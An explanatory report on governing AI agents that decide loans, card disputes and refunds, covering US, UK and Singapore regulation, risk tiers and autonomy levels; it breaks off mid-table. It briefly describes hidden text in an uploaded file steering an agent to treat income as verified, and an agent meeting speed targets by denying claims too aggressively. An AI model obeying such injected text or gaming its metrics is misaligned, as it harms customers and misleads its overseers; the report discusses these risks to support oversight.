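# Governing AI agents that make consequential decisions about customers

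## What it means for an AI agent to decide a customer's case

An AI agent is a system that uses an AI model to choose its own steps toward a goal and carries them out with software tools. Banks, insurers and retailers have begun to use agents in work that determines whether a customer gets a loan, gets money back or keeps an account. Governing these agents means deciding how much they may do before a person reviews the case, what the customer learns about the outcome, and who is responsible if it is wrong. Most of the examples below come from banking, which has the most developed rules on these questions.

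### From scorecard to agent

Companies automated decisions about customers long before they had agents. A credit scorecard assigns points to a fixed set of facts about an applicant, such as missed payments and years at the same address, and adds them up. The same facts always produce the same score, and the score has no effect until someone acts on it. A rules engine applies conditions such as "refuse if debt payments exceed 40% of income". It can refuse thousands of people, but only on grounds that somebody wrote down in advance. A chatbot built on a language model can handle free text, which scorecards and rules engines cannot, but it only produces text in return. It may mislead a customer, sometimes expensively, but it does not change the customer's records.

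An agent starts with a goal, such as "resolve this dispute under the bank's policy", and a set of tools. The model then works in a loop. It drafts a plan and requests a tool call, such as fetching the credit report, searching the policy manual or opening a file the customer uploaded. Ordinary software runs the call and returns the result, which the model reads before it picks the next step. The loop ends when the model treats the goal as met or passes the case to a person. Some tools only look up information, while others take actions such as posting a credit, sending a letter or closing an account. Because every call passes through ordinary software, the company can use that software to block some calls. A limit enforced by software or procedure outside the model is called a guardrail.

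In *The Next Wave Arrives* (2025), the research institute FinRegLab emphasizes execution, writing that agentic systems can "make and execute decisions without ongoing human engagement". The consultancy Deloitte says three properties separate agents from other models: they work out their own approach to a goal, connect to tools and to other agents, and run with little or no supervision. Marketing departments use the term "agentic" more loosely. Global Finance's *AI In Finance* applies it to a BBVA Peru assistant that searches product manuals and regulations and returns answers, which is useful but does not involve deciding a customer's case.

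An agent can call the scorecard or the rules engine as a tool instead of replacing it. If the agent then enters the wrong income, the decision can be wrong even though the scoring formula is sound.

### Who decides, and when a person looks

A consequential decision is one with a legal or similarly serious effect on a customer, such as refusing credit or rejecting a claim. The deployer is the company that uses an agent on its customers' cases, whether it built or bought the agent. Autonomy means how much the agent may decide and do before a person approves or reviews its work. The deployer chooses the level of autonomy, which is separate from how capable the model is. For example, the same agent can either draft a refusal for a loan officer to sign or send the refusal itself.

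A human in the loop must approve each decision before it takes effect, while a human on the loop watches the agent act and can step in. The difference is large for customers, because stopping an agent does not help those who have already received its letters. It is also large for deployers. Deloitte argues that putting a person at every step of an agent's work could defeat the purpose of using an agent, and recommends that banks consider on-the-loop supervision.

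### A loan application

Larch Bank is an invented US lender that receives 2,000 personal loan applications a month. One comes from a nurse who works shifts at two hospitals and wants $12,000 to pay off her credit cards. Larch lends only if the applicant's monthly debt payments, including the new loan, stay within 40% of gross monthly income. The nurse's payments would come to $1,500. Suppose Larch has handed her whole case to an agent.

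1. The agent checks her identity and decides whether the file is complete. If it misreads her driving licence, or keeps asking for a document she has already sent, the application lapses. She has no loan, and the bank's records show no refusal.
2. It decides which records to fetch. It may pull the credit report of someone else with her name, or open records that have no place in a credit decision.
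3. It reads the documents and settles on a figure for her income. The true figure is $4,000 a month. If the agent overlooks some of the second hospital's payslips, it may arrive at $3,600. An uploaded file can also carry hidden text that steers the model, such as an instruction to treat the income as verified.
4. It calls the scorecard, works out the ratio and applies the policy. At $4,000 the ratio is 37.5% and she passes; at $3,600 it is 41.7% and she fails. The arithmetic is right both times. Larch also allows exceptions for applicants with "stable employment", and the agent decides whether two part-time jobs count.
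5. It approves, refuses, sets a rate or refers the case to a loan officer. An agent that refers too few cases settles the hard ones alone. Deloitte gives the example of a loan agent that declines applicants without a clear rationale, which could breach fair lending law.
6. It carries the decision out. It pays the money, perhaps into the wrong account, or it records the refusal and sends an adverse action notice, in which a US lender must state its specific reasons for refusing credit. The nurse's notice would cite insufficient income. That matches the agent's file and is false about her.

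The damage in this case happened at the third step and surfaced at the sixth, with nothing wrong in between. In Daly (2026), *Why Major Banks Are Reining in Agentic AI*, Chris Dimitriadis of ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, says that auditors who used to check single steps must now test the full path an agent takes, including unexpected paths.

Volume also matters. At Larch, an error in 1% of applications affects 20 people a month, or 240 a year. If twenty loan officers each make one mistake, they will probably hurt twenty unrelated applicants, whereas one agent with a recurring flaw may hurt the same kind of applicant every time, in this case people with two employers.

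### A disputed card payment

Larch also receives 10,000 disputed card payments a month. In one, a cardholder says he paid $240 for a chair that never came. If the bank accepts his claim, it can start a chargeback, which takes the payment back from the merchant through the card network.

The agent first decides whether a stranger used the card, the merchant failed to deliver, or the shop charged twice. This classification determines what evidence counts, so a good claim can fail if the agent gets it wrong. The chair case would fail at once if it were filed as fraud, because the man did make the purchase. The agent also decides whether to credit him the $240 during the inquiry and whether to block his card. An agent that is too strict leaves honest customers short of money or stranded abroad without a working card, while one that is too lenient pays people who are lying.

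Some buyers keep the goods and contest the charge anyway, which the trade calls "friendly fraud". *Payments entrepreneur strikes again* (Dautner, 2026) describes this as part of a surge in contested payments. Merchants have started to respond with their own agents. On one payment platform, they can now have an agent handle the dispute workflow, according to *Maverick Payments Integrates Findustry AI Agent to Automate Chargeback Rebuttals* (PYMNTS, 2026). So when Larch's agent gathers the evidence, it may be reading a document that another company's agent wrote to win the dispute, and it may accept a tracking number that belongs to a different parcel.

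The agent then upholds or rejects the claim. It would naturally check the cardholder's history, but someone who has filed five disputes this year may be cheating or may just shop at bad websites. The agent's goal can also cause harm. Deloitte describes how an agent with ambiguous or incomplete instructions could maximise the speed of resolution "by denying claims too aggressively". Every case would close on time, so a manager who tracked only closing times would see an improvement.

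Last, the agent makes the temporary credit final or takes it back, files the chargeback, and writes to the customer. It could mistakenly take back the same $240 twice. If several agents share the work, one could close the case assuming that another had filed the chargeback when none had.

Disputes are a tempting place to start using AI agents because each one involves a small sum. Assuming, for illustration, that a person needs fifteen minutes per dispute, 10,000 disputes a month would take 2,500 hours, the work of about sixteen full-time staff. A 1% error rate would mean wrong decisions for 100 customers a month.

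### The same pattern outside banking

An insurer's agent can read photographs and policy wording, decide whether a storm or old age brought down a roof, and pay or reject the claim. A retailer's agent can decide whether to refund a customer who says the parcel was empty. Payment companies and online marketplaces close accounts on signs of fraud, which may be the harshest of these decisions because the account holder can lose access to money or income before having any chance to object. Some mistakes are easier for the company to put right than others. A retailer can still pay a late refund in full, but a late insurance payment does not make up for a winter that a family spent without a roof.

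Refunds are also where suppliers have publicly gone furthest. PYMNTS's *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (2026) covers new functions that Amazon's cloud business added to its customer service agents at the start of December. Such a launch shows what retailers can buy, but not how many of them let the agent pay refunds without human involvement.

### What companies have handed over by late 2026

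In the live uses that large banks describe in any detail, the agent assists an employee. More than 18,000 customer service staff at Bank of America use EricaAssist during calls, as Bacudo (2026) reports in *Bank of America adds AI to EricaAssist for faster calls*. The agent summarises why the client is calling, gathers information and suggests next steps, and the bank says it cuts nearly a minute from the average call. The Canadian bank BMO announced an agent for credit card transaction problems on 6 November 2026. It is also for employees, according to PYMNTS's *BMO Turns to Agentic AI to Resolve Card Issues* (2026). Scotiabank followed within two weeks with two agents for its bankers. The bank says they complete financial analysis in under a minute instead of an hour and make credit reviews up to 30% faster, as Kervin (2026) reports in *Scotiabank launches agentic AI tool to give bankers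 more client time*.

These products come close to the two Larch cases but do not make the decision. The same is true of a dispute service from Visa and the software company ServiceNow. Its agents flag low-value disputes and analyse data such as how many disputes a customer has filed, but American Banker's *Visa, Mastercard accelerate AI tools for businesses* states that they will not resolve the disputes.

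Some sources make larger claims, mostly without naming a bank. In McKinsey's *Banking and AI*, one of the firm's consultants describes credit and customer onboarding processes "largely automated through agentic AI", while a colleague in the same conversation says that most institutions are running many pilots and very few have scaled. The British trade body techUK says in *Agents of Change* (2026) that the deployments it documents are production systems, not pilots. Its examples include fraud detection in live contact centres, research in capital markets and the pricing of supply chain risk. None of these involves an agent refusing a loan, though a fraud alert can lead to a blocked payment.

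Surveys do not settle how often agents decide customers' cases. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit group, found in June 2026 that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those firms gave them autonomy, according to CIO Dive. The law firm Burges Salmon, in *An eye on AI in financial services*, reports a global survey in which over half of firms were experimenting with agents but only about 21% had got past the pilot stage. It suspects that the 21% are mostly fintechs with products for narrow, repeatable tasks. The two surveys may have covered different firms, and may well have defined agents differently. Alexander and Xiao (2026), in *An agentic bank?*, advise taking adoption claims "with a pinch of salt" because the industry has no clear definition. Neither headline figure separates agents that reject claims from agents that sort documents. The named cases are better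 evidence, and they suggest that agents at large banks prepare consequential decisions much more often than they make them.

In October 2026, several large banks restricted AI agents that belonged to customers, not the banks' own agents. People had given their passwords to outside assistants, and Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that banks often could not tell whether such an agent was following its user's instructions. Morgan Stanley began blocking outside agents, while JPMorgan, Bank of America and Citi restricted them. According to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026), the rule that emerged lets these agents view accounts but not move money on their own. *BMO, CIBC, RBC, TD Bank block personal AI agents* (Lagerquist, 2026) names BMO among the Canadian banks blocking such agents, eight days before BMO announced its own. These decisions are consistent, because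 a bank chooses its own agent's tools and keeps its logs but can do neither for an outside agent.

Banks have different reasons for holding back their own agents. Finadium's *Evident*, a summary of work by the research firm Evident, reports that BNY and Capital One keep people in the loop "at every turn" even where they launch agentic tools. (An earlier Deloitte article described BNY's agents as working autonomously on coding and on validating payment instructions, so the description depends on the task and perhaps on who is giving it.) One executive told Evident that the risk team was already fully occupied with keeping AI away from clients' money, before anyone proposed letting agents make decisions about it. Another could not see why agents act as they do and expected this to cause problems with regulators. A third found it hardest to connect agents to the bank's old mainframes, an obstacle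 that money will remove. Cécile De Sousa, chief operating officer for Asia-Pacific at the French bank Natixis, has a more basic objection. She says in TechRound that payments are a bank's most critical function, and that she finds it difficult to comprehend relying on agents for them, or even supervising "an army of agents".

Supervisors and bank chiefs nonetheless expect agents to take on more of these decisions. In spring 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, wrote that banks "may consider expanding" their use of agentic AI for material financial decisions. Goodwin's *OCC report signals AI governance guidance is on the horizon* (2026) quotes the passage along with the agency's warnings about explainability and validation. CS Setty, chairman of the State Bank of India, said in September that institutions will need clear frameworks as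 agents go from recommending to executing, according to IANS's *Agentic AI could drive banking efficiencies as adoption scales* (2026).

### Where the three views part

People who agree on all of this still disagree about what should happen next. Some think existing duties are enough. In their view, Larch owes the nurse the same fair treatment and true reasons whether a clerk, a formula or an agent handled her file, and regulators should enforce that. Others would increase agents' autonomy in steps matched to risk, letting them decide cases like the $240 dispute well before cases like the loan refusal. Still others want the law to guarantee a human decision in serious cases and to ban some uses, whatever the deployer's test results. Much of this disagreement is about facts. The case for new law is weaker if agents apply policy evenly and the reasons they give are the real ones. If agents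 make mistakes, extending their autonomy in steps looks reasonable if guardrails contain the errors and monitoring finds them within days, but not if monitoring finds them only after a year of wrongful loan refusals. A right to a human decision is worth having only if human reviewers catch the agent's mistakes, and existing duties protect customers only if someone can be held responsible for those mistakes.

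## The view that existing duties already cover AI agents

Those who think existing duties are enough rely on technology-neutral rules, which apply to a decision no matter who or what made it. For instance, if Larch Bank refuses the nurse a loan because she is married, it breaks US credit law even if an agent made the decision.

A law about AI agents would have to define them. Suppose a language model reads the nurse's payslips, a scorecard produces her score, a rules engine applies the 40% limit and a clerk clicks "refuse". A statute on agents might well not cover this arrangement, although the model can misread her income just as an agent could. A bank could also rearrange its process to fall outside the definition. A duty that applies to every refusal avoids both problems.

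Stricter rules for agents could leave customers worse off. If Larch's loan officers misread one payslip in fifty and its agent misreads one in two hundred, a rule that makes the agent too expensive to use would result in four times as many misread payslips.

British regulators have openly adopted this view. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how UK financial firms treat their customers, plans no extra regulations for AI. It argues that relying on existing frameworks is the best approach to a fast-moving technology, though it claims only that they "mitigate many of the risks". UK Finance (2025), the banks' trade body, also warns against introducing new rules or guidance for agents too early. Its members would bear the cost of such rules, so its support carries less weight than the regulator's.

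### What Larch owes the nurse

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 bans US lenders from discriminating by race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age. It also protects applicants who receive public assistance or who have used their rights under consumer credit law.

Regulation B, which fills in the Act's details, has for decades barred lenders from discounting or excluding income because it comes from part-time work, though they may consider the amount and how likely the income is to continue. If Larch's agent decides that the nurse's jobs are not "stable employment" simply because they are part-time, Larch has probably broken this rule.

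Regulation B also requires a lender to tell an applicant its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. An application is complete once the lender has the information it normally collects. So if the agent keeps asking for a payslip that the nurse has already sent, the 30 days have already started, even though the bank's records show the application as incomplete.

However, none of these rules requires Larch to get her income right. An agent that accidentally overlooks the second hospital's payslips has not refused her on a forbidden ground. The law addresses that mistake mainly by requiring the adverse action notice to give the true reasons.

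### What Larch owes the cardholder

US law sets firmer requirements for disputes. Regulation Z covers credit cards, while Regulation E covers debit cards and other electronic transfers, so the rules for the missing chair depend on how the customer paid.

| | Credit card (Regulation Z) | Debit card (Regulation E) |
|---|---|---|
| Does non-delivery count as an error? | Yes | Generally no; the customer relies on the card network's chargeback rules |
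| Customer's time to report an error | 60 days after the bank sends the first statement showing it | 60 days after the bank sends the first statement showing it |
| Bank's time to resolve it | Two complete billing cycles, and never more than 90 days | 10 business days, or 45 days if the bank provisionally credits the account; 90 days for some payments, including purchases in shops |
| The money in the meantime | The customer may withhold the disputed amount | The customer gets the provisional credit if the bank needs the extra time |

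Suppose the man paid by credit card, Larch receives his letter on 1 June, and his billing cycles close on the 15th of each month. Larch must acknowledge the letter by 1 July and resolve the dispute by 15 August. Until then it may not try to collect the $240 or report him as delinquent for withholding it. It may reject his claim only if it conducts a reasonable investigation and determines that the seller delivered or sent the chair as agreed. A tracking number for somebody else's parcel does not establish that, even if the merchant's agent presented it convincingly.

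These rules already forbid the failure that Deloitte described, in which an agent speeds up disputes by denying them. Such an agent would meet every deadline and still break the duty to investigate. Classifying the dispute, the agent's first step, is also a legal matter under these rules. If the agent treats a credit card purchase as a debit card purchase, it may tell the man that he has no claim under federal law when he has one.

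The same protection also covers some retail purchases. A shopper who paid by credit card for a parcel that arrived empty can dispute the charge with the bank, even if the shop's refund agent denied the claim. If an online marketplace closes a seller's account, the seller has no comparable federal procedure and depends largely on the marketplace's terms. The case for relying on existing duties is therefore strongest in banking, where there are more of them.

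### How banks check their models

A ban on discrimination does not give a bank a way to check whether its scorecard discriminates, or even works. Since 2011 US supervisors have dealt with such questions through model risk management, the practice of testing, approving and monitoring quantitative models in proportion to the harm they could do. The Federal Reserve and the OCC set out this practice in SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026 they and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced that guidance with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

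In Larch's case, the bank first judges the scorecard's materiality, which depends on how much business relies on the output and how important that use is. The scorecard is material because it helps decide 2,000 loan applications a month. A model that forecasts the number of phone calls on Monday may not be material. If it isn't, Larch can just list it and watch for changes in how staff use it.

Reviewers then validate the scorecard, normally before its first use. They examine whether the design makes sense, whether the data suit Larch's applicants and how the scorecard performed in tests. They also set out where the scorecard should not be used. If the bank urgently needs a model before they finish, it can restrict the model's use or monitor it more closely in the meantime.

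Validation is of little use if nobody can act on it, so the guidance calls for "effective challenge". Reviewers need enough expertise to find a flaw, enough independence to report it and enough standing to get it fixed. A junior analyst whose bonus depends on the scorecard's launch may have the expertise but lacks the independence and standing.

Outcomes analysis then compares the model's output with what happened. If the scorecard predicted that 4% of a group of borrowers would default and 7% did, Larch may need to recalibrate or rebuild it. Monitoring continues this work as applicants, products and the economy change. The comparison misses wrongful refusals, a serious weakness for customers, because Larch never learns whether a person it refused would have repaid. The bank has to look for these mistakes in another way, for instance by having staff reread a sample of refused files.

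The 2026 guidance is looser than its predecessor. SR 11-7 called for a review of each model at least once a year, whereas SR 26-2 lets the timing vary with the model and its use. The agencies expect the new version to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and Larch could easily be smaller. They also say they will not criticise a bank for departing from the guidance, although they may still act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or unsafe or unsound practices.

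The most important change for AI agents is a footnote in which the agencies exclude generative and agentic AI from the guidance because it is "novel and rapidly evolving". They add there that a bank's own risk management and governance practices should guide its controls for any tool the guidance does not cover.

At Larch, the guidance covers the scorecard, assuming it is a fairly complex statistical model. It does not cover the debt-to-income calculation, which is simple arithmetic. Oddly, it also does not cover the agent, even though the nurse lost her loan because of the agent, not the scorecard.

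Those who favour existing duties can reply that the methods in the guidance can be used on agents even if the guidance itself does not apply to them. Larch can assess how much harm the agent could do, have independent staff test it on old files, and compare its income figures with the payslips. The guidance's approach to vendor products could also be used for agents that a bank has bought. When a vendor withholds its code or data, the bank should still understand the product's design and check its performance. These steps are sensible, but the guidance does not recommend them for agents.

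The agencies also promised a request for information about banks' use of AI. Such a request invites comments but sets no standard, so it does not fill the gap by itself.

### The OCC's framework for its examiners

The OCC addressed agents directly on 4 November 2026, in Bulletin 2026-54. *Super Intelligence* (OCC, 2026) introduces a framework that examiners can use to review a bank's use of "super intelligence" (SI), the agency's term for AI since that autumn. The framework covers activities including credit decisions, payments, fraud detection and customer service. The OCC notes that it prepared the document with the help of SI and that a human reviewed and approved it.

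*OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against the framework and does not intend it to create new expectations or enforceable standards. Under the framework, examiners should not treat SI as a separate category of risk. If Larch's agent pays out on false claims, that is an operational or fraud loss, and if it misapplies Regulation Z, that is a compliance failure, just as it would be if an employee did the same.

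The main principle is that a bank's controls "could increase" with the consequences of an agent's failure or misuse. Technical sophistication matters less. The OCC's example is a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions, which could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft documents. The agency attaches illustrative risk tiers to this principle, but most of the framework consists of sixteen components that it groups into six pillars. For Larch's dispute agent they would raise questions such as these:

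- Purpose: which actions may the agent take? Larch might let it post a temporary credit but not close an account.
- Risk: what happens if it is wrong? A mistaken credit of $240 is easier to reverse than a block on a traveller's only card.
- Control: what stops an improper action? This pillar includes human approval, data quality, privacy and security.
- Oversight: who watches the agent, and which executive is accountable for it?
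- Resilience: can Larch detect a fault, switch the agent off and keep working? The deadlines in Regulations E and Z keep running while the agent is down.
- Assurance: what evidence shows that the controls still work? Examiners would look at tests, records, audits and the bank's checks on its vendors.

The OCC's framework looks like a compromise between the view that existing duties suffice and the view that autonomy should rise in steps. The OCC keeps the existing duties and gives its examiners better questions to ask, but concedes that agents make those duties harder to meet. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm summary, states that "SI does not change the bank's underlying legal obligations". It adds that the technology's complexity, opacity and speed may make it harder to see how a requirement applies, explain an outcome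 or detect a breach.

### The FCA and the Consumer Duty

British financial firms have a broader duty than American ones. The Consumer Duty requires them to avoid causing foreseeable harm, give customers the information they need and support them in pursuing their financial objectives. The FCA lists it among the existing rules that apply to AI, along with those that hold senior managers accountable for their part of the business.

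If a UK lender's agent keeps refusing loans because it misses payslips from second employers, and a few complaints reveal the pattern, further refusals of the same kind are foreseeable harm. The FCA could object without a rule about payslips or agents. In the US, a nurse refused a loan for this reason would have to fit her complaint into a narrower rule.

The FCA applied this reasoning to agents in late November 2026 in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). Albu (2026) reports in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that the firm and its senior managers remain responsible for compliance, whether the firm built the system or bought it. Firms must be able to show that they understand how much autonomy a system has, what risks it creates, and which controls it needs in real time and under stress. The last requirement is demanding because a dispute agent that works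 well in an ordinary week may fail when an airline collapses and thousands of passengers claim refunds at once.

Much of the statement concerns agents that act for consumers, such as an assistant that moves a person's savings or arranges a loan. Some of these products need the FCA's authorisation, and a company cannot avoid this requirement by calling itself a technology provider. Banks also have to consider how to recognise a customer's agent, what the customer has allowed it to do and whether to accept its payment instructions. Several North American banks had refused such instructions a month earlier. The part of the statement that applies to the nurse's case, where the agent works for the lender, is short and mostly restates the old position on responsibility.

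The FCA had reached that position after a long inquiry, the Mills Review of AI in retail financial services, which it launched in January 2026. The review made seven recommendations. None was for a separate AI regime, according to the law firm Freeths' *FCA’s Mills Review*, which warns clients not to assume that regulation will therefore be light. TLT's *FCA publishes landmark Mills Review into AI and retail financial services* says the review found the overall framework sound and designed to adapt as business models change. A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* expects the Consumer Duty and the senior managers' rules to remain as they are, with some clarification of how they apply to autonomous AI.

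### Do general duties leave firms guessing?

One objection to this view is that a duty to avoid foreseeable harm does not specify how many old disputes a bank should test an agent on, or how many wrong refusals are too many. The law firm Latham & Watkins writes in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026) that firms welcomed the FCA's promise not to introduce AI-specific rules but have found it hard to work out how the existing rules apply in new situations. The House of Commons Treasury Committee recommended that the FCA publish comprehensive, practical guidance by the end of 2026.

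Even industry lobbyists accept part of this. TheCityUK's *FCA review into the long-term impact of AI in retail financial services* reports that its members want "targeted clarity" about the Consumer Duty and managers' accountability, especially where a firm depends on unregulated technology suppliers. Some members would like worked examples, but others fear that these would "harden into de facto prescriptive rules".

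On 19 October 2026 the FCA published examples of good and poor practice in *AI in financial services* (2026), a report that draws on its supervision of firms and on the trials in its AI Lab. The report covers the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience. In it the FCA also warns against relying too heavily on AI providers, according to O'Hanlon's *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers* (2026). By the end of November the FCA was also describing good and poor practice for agents and telling firms that agents need clear limits, as O'Hanlon reports in *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (2026).

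Holders of the existing-duties view can cite this as an example of their method working. The duty stays general, and the regulator explains it through cases, which it can revise far faster than Parliament can amend a statute. They would add that a precise standard also has drawbacks. If a regulator required tests on 1,000 old disputes, banks would run 1,000 tests and stop, even a bank whose agent needed 20,000. The US agencies similarly write in SR 26-2 that a similar model may present different risks at two banks.

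It is less clear that firms have understood the message. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports that lawyers expect the FCA to take action over failings in the use of AI that it has detected at more than 200 companies. Supporters of existing duties would take this as proof that the duties can be enforced, but with so many firms falling short at once, it's also possible that many did not know what the duties required. Firms may get more precise requirements in any case, since the law firm BCLP, in *AI regulation in financial services*, tells its clients to expect "incremental tightening", particularly on auditability and consumer protection.

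The objection has more force in the US. An examiner who thinks Larch tested its dispute agent too little cannot cite SR 26-2, which excludes agents, or the OCC's framework, which sets no standard. The examiner can still cite a breach of Regulation Z or argue that the bank's practices are unsafe or unsound. But a breach usually means that customers have already lost money, and unsafe or unsound practices are hard to prove when the agent has not yet failed.

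General duties therefore work best where an examiner can check compliance against a record. The record would show whether Larch resolved the chair dispute by 15 August. It is harder to judge whether its agent investigated reasonably, and the nurse's case is harder still. Regulation B excuses certain unintentional mechanical, electronic or clerical errors, including some in adverse action notices, if they happened despite procedures reasonably designed to prevent them. Larch would say that its agent's misreading was such an error and that its procedures were reasonable. Supporters of existing duties would answer that courts have always had to decide what is reasonable, for clerks as much as for software. They would be right, but US supervisors have so far declined to say what reasonable procedures are for an agent that reads payslips, and a court might not do so until years after the nurse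 was turned down.

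## The view that autonomy should rise in steps matched to risk

Supporters of graduated autonomy say that which procedures are reasonable depends on what the agent can do to a customer. They would let an agent act alone where mistakes are small and easy to undo, and require a person's approval where mistakes are serious. As evidence of good performance builds up, the agent could act alone in more cases.

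Their main argument is that no single rule suits everything an agent does. If a regulator required a person to approve every action, Larch Bank's staff would have to sign off on each search of the policy manual and each refund of a $5 fee. Customers would wait longer for their money, and reviewers would have less time for loan refusals, where a second look might matter. If the regulator instead let agents act alone once they passed a standard test, a test easy enough for fee refunds would also let an agent refuse mortgages alone. A test of middling difficulty would be too strict for the refunds and still too lax for the mortgages.

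Several US regulators already reason this way. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, wants a lighter regulatory touch for low-risk AI, as Campbell (2026) reports in *Bowman*. In insurance, the NAIC, the association of state insurance regulators, has drafted questionnaires for examining insurers' use of AI. If the answers to the first one show that the use is limited or low-risk, the regulator can stop there. The OCC and the Federal Reserve, meanwhile, have begun asking banks to map their use of AI in higher-risk areas, such as lending and sanctions screening, and to say whether they have "kill switches", according to The Daily Record (2026).

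### Singapore's framework for agents

Singapore has the most developed government guidance of this kind. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) released the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI on 22 January 2026, for companies that build or buy agents. The ministry's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026), sets out the framework's four dimensions.

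The first is to assess and limit the risks before deployment. The ministry traces those risks to an agent's access to sensitive data and its ability to change things, such as by updating a customer database or making a payment. A company should therefore choose suitable tasks and restrict the agent's autonomy, tools and data. If Larch's dispute agent can read a cardholder's transactions but can only draft letters, a mistake has no effect until an employee sends the letter. If the agent can also post credits, a mistake can move money directly. Larch can thus lower the risk by removing a tool, even if it cannot improve the model.

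The second dimension is human accountability. The company defines significant checkpoints at which a person must approve the agent's work. Larch would probably require approval before the agent refuses a loan, but not before it fetches documents. The ministry warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust a system too much because it has been reliable. This is a problem for anyone who wants to give an agent more autonomy because of its good record, since the same record makes reviewers less careful.

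The third dimension is technical controls, including baseline tests and limiting the agent to an approved list of services. The law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners adds in *Singapore launches new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* that companies should roll out agents gradually and keep monitoring them after deployment.

The fourth is end-user responsibility. Companies should tell users what the agent can do, what data it can reach and what users are responsible for, and they should consider training employees to supervise it. This advice is much more useful to a loan officer who works with an agent than to the nurse, who did not choose Larch's agent and cannot control it.

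IMDA published version 1.5 of its framework on 20 May 2026. It drew on feedback from more than 60 companies and added case studies involving PwC, Tencent, Workday and Google, among others, according to MLex's *Singapore unveils updated agentic AI governance framework at ATxSummit* (2026). The law firm Baker McKenzie notes in *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) that the new material covers multi-agent systems, agents from outside suppliers and automation bias. Another firm, Rajah & Tann, says in *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI Updated with Case Studies* that the examples should help other organisations apply the framework. Such case studies are good evidence that a company can follow the recommendations, but weaker evidence that customers fare better as a result. Companies seldom volunteer their failures, and the four named here are a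 consultancy and three technology companies, whose work differs from that of a lender that turns people down.

### Risk tiers for US examiners

The OCC's framework for examiners includes an illustrative method for sorting agents into risk tiers. The framework is not binding, but banks typically follow such guidance closely, as Schroeder (2026) reports in *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners*.

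The OCC suggests that banks classify a use by its potential consequences, the degree of human oversight and the transfer of agency, which roughly means how much of the deciding and doing has passed from employees to software. Morrison Foerster's more detailed factors include whether the bank can reverse the decision, how sensitive the data are, how well the bank can explain the outcome, how wide the agent's permissions are and which other systems depend on the agent. Letting Larch's dispute agent close accounts should raise its tier even if the model stayed the same, while a more capable model alone might well leave the tier unchanged. A bank may therefore reassess each use after a material change as well as before launch.

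The OCC says that, in a higher tier, a bank may need tighter limits on autonomy, more direct human oversight and more independent validation. The degree of human involvement may also depend on volume. High volume makes it expensive to review each case, but it also lets a flaw reach more customers before anyone notices.

The Conference of State Bank Supervisors, the state agencies' umbrella group, gave state examiners their own playbook on 16 September 2026, seven weeks before the OCC's framework. It contains questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). The playbook also covers state-licensed financial companies that are not banks, according to the group's announcement on Targeted News Service, so a non-bank lender could face similar questions.

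Both documents cover generative AI, which the federal guidance on model risk leaves out. PYMNTS's *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (2026) points out this gap in discussing the state document. The two differ mainly in which banks they cover, since the OCC's examiners visit national banks. Both are aids for examiners, so Larch would still have to classify its own agents and defend those classifications, whether it has a state or national charter.

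### Five levels of autonomy

A risk tier describes how much harm a use could do, but a company also needs a scale for how much the agent does alone. Engineers have had such scales for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for companies that build their own agents, traces them to a ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea equipment. It cites the levels of driving automation as an example that both regulators and industry use. For agents, it adopts the five levels in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) and calls for stricter controls at the higher ones.

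Feng and colleagues define each level by the role that remains for the user, the person or system that gives the agent its task. At Larch this would be a loan officer:

1. Operator. The officer runs the case and calls on the agent for help, for example to summarise a credit report. The agent may suggest a step but does not take it until the officer agrees. This level suits expert work with high stakes.
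2. Collaborator. The officer and the agent divide the work. The agent might total the payslips while the officer judges whether the nurse's employment is stable, and the officer can take over the agent's part at any time.
3. Consultant. The agent leads and asks the officer for advice, such as how the bank usually treats a second job. The officer can comment and request changes but may be unable to edit the work directly.
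4. Approver. The agent handles the case and turns to the officer only when it is stuck or reaches an action that needs approval. This level suits large numbers of lower-stakes decisions.
5. Observer. The agent does everything. The officer can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch, but cannot correct a single case.

Feng and colleagues doubt that the fifth level is worth its risks in most settings, because small errors can compound over many steps. They make exceptions for closed test environments and for tasks so complex that human intervention makes the result worse.

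The fourth level raises the hardest problems for consequential decisions. Approvers may lose interest and start to rubber-stamp requests. The agent may also fail to recognise that an action is consequential, so nobody sees it. Larch can avoid some of this by writing the list of actions that need approval into ordinary software, so that the agent does not choose when to ask. But the software can only catch actions it can identify by name. It can hold back a letter headed "refusal", but it would miss a decision to ignore a payslip, because that looks like ordinary reading.

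The authors also separate autonomy from power, since an agent with only a calculator can run unattended all night and still have little power. A bank can also buy a better model without giving it more freedom, which supports the graduated view. However, the scale is limited for customers because it measures the control that Larch's employees have over the agent, and the nurse has no role at any of the five levels.

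### Where Larch's two cases belong

It would be natural to put the dispute agent in a low tier and the loan agent in a high one. That is too coarse, since each agent takes several kinds of action and some are much more harmful than others. A supporter of graduated autonomy might sort them like this:

| Action | If the agent is wrong | Can Larch undo it? | Reasonable arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
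| Ask the cardholder for a receipt | He loses a few minutes | Yes | Agent acts alone |
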